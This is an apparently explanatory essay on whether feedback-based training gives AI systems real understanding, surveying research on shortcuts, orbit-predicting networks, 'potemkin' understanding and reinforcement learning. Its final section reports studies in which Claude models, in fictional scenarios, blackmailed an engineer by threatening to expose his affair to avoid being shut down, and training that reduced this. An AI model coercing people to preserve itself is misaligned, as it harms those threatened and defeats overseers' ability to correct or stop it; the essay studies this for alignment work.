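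Block left open the possibility of intelligent machines, though people sometimes cite his machine against AI. He considered the objection that, by his reasoning, any artificial system's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He answered that if we ever make an intelligent machine, we will probably do so by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. His table lacked a "richness" of information processing, which he thought might have something to do with applying abstract principles. The clock-arithmetic network applies one abstract principle to one kind of sum, so it has at least a little of what Block had in mind. He admitted he couldn't say how much more would be needed.

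## Where trained systems give right answers and still fail

The networks that learned clock arithmetic and Othello picked up the structure behind their training examples. Other networks score just as well using much cruder methods, and they are the best evidence for the modest version of the thesis, that current training tends to produce right answers without understanding.

### Judging a film by its cast

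A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training cases for reasons unrelated to the subject. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes one that GPT-2 learned when Eshuijs and colleagues trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative. In the data, some actors' names were associated with positive reviews and others with negative ones. The model labelled the reviews reliably, but parts of it used the actor's name to influence the label before the rest of the model had processed the review. When the researchers swapped the name for one associated with the opposite label, the model's answer often changed.

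Training did not discourage this, because relying on the name earned the same score as relying on the review wherever the two agreed. People take shortcuts too, such as the pupil Queloz and Beckmann mention who solves word problems by adding whenever "more" appears and subtracting whenever "less" does. A teacher who noticed this would doubt that the pupil understood the problems, and we have the same reason to doubt that the film classifier understands the reviews.

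A similar test can also count in a model's favour. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver results. Asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed its internal feature for pre-eclampsia, its first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. In this case at least, the original suggestion therefore depended on the diagnosis and not just on which words tend to occur together.

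### Orbits without the law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and encoded the positions at regular intervals as a sequence of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

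Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that uses this force to predict orbits should learn to output it from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict orbits and gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the forces in about 9,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

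The search itself worked, since the program found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. Another worry is that a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have worked out every force from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its answers fitted another wrong formula.

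The five formulas may make the network seem more disordered than it was, though. They all describe the answers of a single network, and a program that fits formulas to messy numbers can return very different formulas for different samples. The result shows that the network didn't use Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network used five different laws instead.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with ten force values per system, and asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small. Some physicists might also fail to recognise the unlabelled numbers, but the models were told that the positions belonged to a planet orbiting the sun.

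Like the orbit network, Kepler predicted orbits well but had the force wrong. He thought the Sun's influence weakened in simple proportion to distance. The orbit network seems to have understood the pattern of the orbits without their cause, just as the tide network predicted tides without representing the Moon.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. At the start of training, these tokens carry no information about which bins are close together, so the network has to learn it. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly done so. In its internal map, a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud, and a network that can't tell distances accurately can't compute a force that depends on distance.

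They then trained similar networks on the actual coordinates, adding a little random noise so that small errors didn't build up. One network received the previous 100 positions, and its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. Another received only the last two positions, and its activity encoded the force with a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 for the first network. The same kind of network therefore learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses or closer to Newton's forces depending on how many past positions it received.

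This result is encouraging for the view that feedback can teach a system the reasons for things, but it has limits. Every planet in the new experiment orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position. The evidence that the network encodes the force comes from probes, which don't establish that the network uses it. Restricting the network to two recent positions also supplied part of the answer, because Newton's law needs only those two to give the next one. The Kepler-like network made better predictions far ahead, so prediction error alone would have favoured it.

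### Defining a rhyme scheme without using it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for more cases like this. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model got a definition right, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.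 The table shows how often these answers were wrong. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% in the first column.

| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
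| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

(Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figures for judging examples, so that 1 meant no better than chance. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to this, but then halves the other two columns as well, which the researchers had never doubled.)

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question about the definition will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand. The researchers call correct answers without understanding "potemkins", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

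The argument needs a comparison with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't make one. The forum post's author points out that students memorise definitions they can't apply, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That seems right for haikus and less certain for game theory.

GPT-4o's mistake is stranger than a student's because the model had everything it needed to avoid it. A person would probably have reread the poem and changed the word. In another test, the researchers asked models for an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did so only about 2% of the time. This suggests much of the inconsistency came from answering without checking. But that can't explain all of it, since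 DeepSeek-R1 still got half of the editing tasks wrong.

Queloz and Beckmann think "Potemkin" is the wrong term because it implies that there is nothing behind the façade. A language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and a good one may be unused, misapplied or overridden by others. They cite work by Rai and colleagues on models that failed to balance brackets. The models already had reliable mechanisms for the task, and amplifying these raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%.

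Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always made legal turns, but its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off its course. They concluded that it had come nowhere near recovering the real street map. In 2026, however, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. On unusual journeys, the network lost track of where the taxi was on that map.

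Nobody has shown that the same thing happened with the rhymes, and Queloz and Beckmann say that behaviour alone can't show whether it did. Still, their account fits the results better than a complete absence of understanding does. GPT-4o had part of what a person who understands rhyme has, but its ability to define and check a rhyme did not reliably control how it wrote the poem. The study's models all date from early 2025 or before, so its error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

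### Two networks that draw the same skull

If two systems give the same output for every input, no test of their answers can tell them apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two such networks and found that they worked very differently.

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the position of a point and gave its colour. A user chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced variations on them. Users had no set target, and over many generations one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into regular layers, then gave a second network the same layout and random parameters and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

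Because the input is just a position, the researchers could display each unit's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of these pictures matched from the early layers on, and separate units handled the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's pictures were a jumble until the final layer, where the halves first matched. The researchers also varied one connection at a time. Changing some connections in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing any of those they tried in the trained network only distorted the picture.

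Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. The network represents one regularity, the symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and mixes features that should be separate. Freeborn makes a similar diagnosis of deep learning systems in general. Similarly, someone who copies a portrait square by square on a grid can get a perfect likeness and still be unable to draw the same face smiling.

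This is good evidence against treating a perfect score as understanding, but weak evidence for the thesis, because both networks came from feedback. Picbreeder's users looked at the results and chose which networks would have descendants, so the experiment compares two kinds of feedback, one of which produced a much better organised network. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training must go wrong, and they examined only three pictures in depth. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) follows their suggestion by adding a term to the training signal meant to encourage the regular patterns seen in Picbreeder's networks.

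It is less clear whether large models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave a total of ten animals for three chickens, two ducks and four geese, also in all three attempts. People can be inconsistent in a similar way. In the 1980s psychologists found that Brazilian children who worked as street vendors could do sums correctly while selling fruit and then get similar sums wrong on paper. We would say those children understood addition in part, or in one setting.

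Kumar and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as models grow, but warn that the models' internal representations may stay fractured. If so, good answers aren't evidence against their hypothesis, and researchers have to test it by examining the mechanisms. The findings so far are mixed. Queloz and Beckmann report that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also supports the more optimistic view, at least for artificial data built from independent parts.

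Recent models still respond to irrelevant wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same problem in formal terms and in the language of biology. The scientific framing affected the results of the three Claude models more than those of the three GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer in every formal case. Psychologists have long known of a similar weakness in people, who accept a bad argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion.

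### Acting well and explaining badly

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that language models can explain a task well and still fail at it, and can also succeed at a task they explain badly. In people, a good explanation is usually a sign that the person can also do the task, which is why teachers often ask pupils to explain their answers.

The models had to improve a measurable result and explain why their changes should work. One task was compiler optimisation, which means choosing how to translate a program so that it runs well, and much of what determines the result is hidden in the hardware. The other was tuning the settings used to train a machine-learning system, where the measurements give more information about what is going wrong. Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as "grounded" if the cause it gave matched the changes that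 followed.

When the causes were hidden, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. The gap reversed when the causes were easier to see, with explanations correct more often than actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told the correct ones from the incorrect ones by their style.

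The total swing of 61 points is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 33 to 91, and the two tasks differ in many ways besides how much a model can observe. Chacón Sartori doesn't claim to have shown that visibility causes the difference.

People can show either half of this pattern. Doctors prescribed aspirin successfully for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many football fans can see what is wrong with their team without being able to fix it. We would credit the doctors with practical skill and the fans with some explanatory understanding. Chacón Sartori's more interesting requirement is that the explanation should guide the action. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed this requirement when it added 36 and 59. It reached 95 by combining an estimate with the last digit, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. People also misreport how they reached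 a decision, but when they say they carried the one, they usually did.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

A real failure can disappear by the next year. ARC-AGI-3 puts test-takers in small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. When the test launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored under 1%. This looked like strong evidence that training had given the models a great deal of knowledge but almost no ability to understand anything new.

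By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anyone who had argued in March that trained systems can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game would have been proved wrong within eight months. Both scores came from the same model, so some of the shortfall on the standard test was due to the setup rather than a lack of ability.

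A score of 100% doesn't show how the model solved the games, and other results from the same month were much worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Epoch AI graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by humans.

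Managers have long made the same complaints about junior staff, and it would be odd to say that an employee who earned 82% on such tasks understood nothing about them. Two of the models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and AI systems had by then produced several major mathematical proofs. This mix of abilities is unusual, since few people who can help prove a famous conjecture would struggle to say which findings in a report matter. That is a good reason not to infer from these systems' success or failure at one task how able they are at another.

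None of these failures by itself supports the words "no amount", because that depends on what more training would have done. For the orbit network there is some evidence. In small experiments with simple waves instead of orbits, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the true position a network's internal map missed, and found that

share missed ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data cuts the share missed by slightly more than half, but doubling the number of bins more than cancels the gain. With 7,000 bins, as in the original orbit experiment, improvement slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

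So a sceptic could fairly have said that adding more of the same data was a poor way to give that network an accurate map. The film classifier is more like the program that stored three Fibonacci numbers. More reviews of the same kind wouldn't expose its shortcut, but a few that broke the pattern would. Liu and colleagues also got their results by changing how the network received positions, while still training it on prediction error. Better evidence for the "no amount" claim would be a failure that persisted through large changes in the data, the signal and the design of the network. The weaknesses that Epoch AI found could turn out to be like that, but so far the evidence covers six models in one month.

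## Whether feedback creates abilities or selects among existing ones

A trainer can reward only what a learner does, so the A-or-B system could never learn to pick A if it never tried A. This suggests another argument for the thesis. If feedback only makes some existing behaviour more common, it might bring out understanding a system already has, but it couldn't produce any.

### Turing's child machine

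In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could converse like an adult. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the child program easy to write. The programmer would see how well one child machine learned, change the design and try again, doing the job that natural selection does in evolution.

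The teacher would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined by their effect on what the machine did next, without assuming that it felt anything. He had taught such a machine a few things, but he said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing thought rewards and punishments could only be part of teaching, because if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

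In a modern system trained on pass-or-fail rewards, each reward carries at most one bit, so a million rewards carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. They carry that much only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, nearly every result is a predictable failure, so the average reward carries 0.14 bits and a million rewards carry about 18 kilobytes. In pretraining, a model that typically gives the right token a probability of 0.25 gets two bits from each token, so it would get a million bits from about four novels.

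A network with a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes, so a million rewards can't have determined most of what it contains. But the 125 kilobytes that a million rewards can carry is enough for a computer program of several thousand lines, and the rule that the clock-arithmetic network learned fits on one line. Turing's limit also applies only to what the teacher tells the pupil, and the pupil can work out more from that. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but in principle they determine the best move in every position. So the limit is a reason to think that rewards teach slowly, but not that they can't teach understanding.

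To remedy this, Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards to get the machine to obey orders in some language, then give most of the lessons in that language. Today's developers do something similar in the opposite order, since a model learns language in pretraining before anyone rewards it.

### Can anyone learn a new concept?

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't give anybody a concept they couldn't already express. This limit would apply however many bits of feedback a learner received.

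Suppose a psychologist shows you cards and tells you which ones are "flurg" until you work out that "flurg" means green or square. According to Fodor, you do this by forming hypotheses and testing them against the cards. But to form the right hypothesis, you must already be able to think *green or square*. You learn from the feedback which of your concepts goes with the word, but you don't gain a new concept. Fodor concluded that every concept we don't build out of others must be innate, notoriously including *carburettor*.

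The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do acquire new concepts, and her main example was counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" by rote, but grab a random handful if you ask for three toys. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Soon afterwards they can use the rest of the list. Carey thought they notice that each step along the list matches adding one object, and extend the pattern. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and roughly compare larger groups, but she argued that neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

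Fodor's defenders answer that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to think *one more*. They may be right, but how much this shows is unclear, because "already able to express" can mean very different things. An untrained network would compute clock arithmetic if its parameters were set correctly, so in one sense it could express the rule from the start, just as a printer's tray of type already contains every novel. But nothing in the network followed the rule until it was trained.

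Fodor's argument is also awkward for a defender of the thesis to use, because he meant it to apply to people. If it works, people understand things using concepts they did not learn. The defender would then have to explain why evolution could supply such concepts but engineers couldn't. Luntley's claim that training needs a pupil who already reasons raises a similar problem.

### "Reward is enough"

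At the opposite extreme, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is having enough to eat. To eat enough, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are, so on their view memory and deception don't need separate rewards.

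Their best evidence was AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and a reward that depended only on who won. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so the roughly 44 million games of chess it played in training gave it less than nine megabytes of information about results. Most of its skill came from working out the consequences of the rules it had been given.

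One criticism is that the hypothesis doesn't explain the hard part, which is how an agent learns to earn a lot of reward. If only an intelligent agent could earn a lot of reward in some environment, then any agent that does so is intelligent. But it doesn't follow that a particular learner will get that far, and Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee of how much experience it would need. AlphaZero could practice over millions of games because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. A squirrel learning where to bury nuts can't fail that many times, because it could starve, and evolution has already shaped its brain before it starts learning.

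In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to treating reward as a single number. They argued that an intelligent agent often has to balance conflicting goals, and that a single total hides how well it is doing on each. An agent that kept separate scores could adjust when its priorities changed, while one that had learned from the total might have to learn again.

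### Counting the attempts

Language models provide a way to test whether rewards create abilities. Researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They call the share of problems solved pass@*k*. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

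A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (its pass@256). If training raises the 2% to 60%, users will see a big improvement, because the model is thirty times as likely to be right on the first try. But pass@256 barely changes, because the model could already produce the solution.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts before this training than after it. In another run, the success rate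 for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

To check whether the original models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working behind one model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one valid solution. They concluded that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't extend the range of problems they can solve.

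However, a pupil who gets a certain problem right once in fifty attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, doesn't yet understand it. In a pass@*k* test the checker picks out the correct attempt, which is a large part of solving the problem. GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and recognise a bad rhyme but still wrote one, so feedback that only made its existing abilities more reliable would have fixed much of what was wrong. Also, with enough attempts, every ability counts as "already there". As Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, though not within any practical number of tries.

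Their own results also count against the strong version of the thesis. When developers trained a small model to reproduce a more capable model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, it solved more problems than the original small model at every number of attempts. Distillation adjusts the same parameters, using prediction error. So the models trained on rewards weren't held back by a limit on what adjusting parameters can do.

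### Replies and further tests

Some later studies support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. In those tests, the model always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers let the original model vary its answers, it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, and a single attempt was right about 24% of the time. Much of the improvement from short training was better formatting. But 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and formatting didn't explain that increase.

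In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model. The probes did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model apparently didn't get better at representing mistakes. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The 94.5% supports them, but the rise doesn't, since selection alone wouldn't be expected to let the model solve new problems.

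Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in the total can also hide gains. Developers often sample eight attempts per problem in training. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably near an eighth, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. The researchers found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

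Some of those gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. But when the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two benchmarks. They then developed a method that gives most weight to such problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30.

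With the usual training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then trained them with rewards as usual, and did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while training with rewards alone lowered it slightly. The method resembles Turing's idea of giving explanations through an unemotional channel and using rewards to reinforce them, but the new ideas presumably came from the teacher.

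### Building new skills out of old ones

Nobody knows exactly what text a large model was trained on, so it is hard to show that one of its skills is new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a network from scratch on an artificial language. The network learned to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, for example by replacing "dff" with "b". The researchers then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. On the harder problems, writing out every step would have exceeded the network's output limit.

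Before training with rewards, the network solved 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterward, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts, because it had begun to merge steps. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", the network learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". It had seen no merged steps in pretraining, and once it found one, it reused it on later problems.

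The researchers also trained a copy of the network to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved faster at first but then stalled. A successful attempt can include an invalid step that happens to do no harm, and imitation preserves that step along with the useful ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

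This experiment makes the distinction between creating and selecting abilities look less clear. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the individual steps until the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will produce the whole solution in about 35% of attempts. Each reward favoured something the model had already done, but the model ends up with an ability that it lacked for all practical purposes. Natural selection similarly produced eyes over many generations by favouring variants that already existed.

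If a system choosing between A and B never picks A, feedback can't reinforce A. But language models normally give every token some probability, however tiny, so the obstacle for them is how long a useful step takes to appear.

Researchers still dispute whether models combine skills so readily in practice. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a language model separate ways of transforming strings of text, then rewarded it for applying one to the result of another. The model could then perform combinations it had never practised, including longer chains. It also became better at combining skills in a different task where it had learned only the individual skills. Training it to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

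Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found nearly the opposite. Their model did arithmetic with eleven numbers that had scrambled names. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They first taught the model to work forwards, backwards, or both ways with the direction chosen at random. They then rewarded correct answers to longer problems.

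| Methods the model had learned | Correct before rewards | Correct after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned which one suited each problem. Models that could use only one method got better at it, if there was room for improvement, but never learned the other. In another test, rewards helped a model solve chains of three to five problems only if it had already seen worked examples of two problems joined together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

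Differences in earlier training may explain part of the conflict. In the experiment with strings of letters, new strategies appeared only if pretraining had given the network suitable sequences of single steps to compress. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which unusually long training reportedly made some previously unreachable problems solvable. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore suggests that rewards mostly select among existing abilities at first, but can build new skills if the model already has the right components and trains for long enough on problems that are hard but not hopeless. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, on problems with a single correct answer, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

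### Training on cases and training on reasons

A reward or a bare example of good behaviour shows a model which answers are good but not why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more from examples that include the reasons. They wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it could stop him by threatening to reveal his affair.

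The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used responses in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

In a third set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this advice did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act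 and why, the rate of bad behaviour went back up to 19%.

This is good evidence that what a training signal contains can matter more than how much of it there is. The model had to generalize from advising other people to acting well itself when it had an email account and faced a threat of shutdown. That is a bigger step than generalizing from one blackmail story to another. We look for the same kind of transfer in people. A child who understands that hitting hurts is less likely to hit the neighbour's boy than one who has learned only "don't hit your sister".

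But the result doesn't show that the model understands the reasons. They were explanations addressed to the user, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds showed that a model's explanation need not match what it does. The model may have learned that text which weighs ethical considerations usually ends in a decent choice, without the considerations affecting the choice. To find out, researchers could suppress the model's internal representation of one reason, such as the harm to the engineer, and see whether its decision changed in the cases where that reason mattered. A similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that its advice about a pregnant patient depended on the diagnosis.

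Kutasov and colleagues suggest another explanation: Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An objection to blackmail doesn't depend on the blackmailer's name, so something else was also affecting its choices, at least before the new training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The training may have selected a different character for the model to play, using knowledge of good and bad characters that it already had.

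Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical training on examples of good behaviour to two models that had earlier been trained on different documents about the values they should have. The models generalised from the same examples to different values. So what a model learns from feedback depends partly on how its earlier training leads it to interpret the examples, much as Luntley argued about children.

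Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the blackmail tests. We would normally say that someone who can explain a principle and reliably acts on it understands it, but we would hesitate if their explanation changed depending on whether we used their name.
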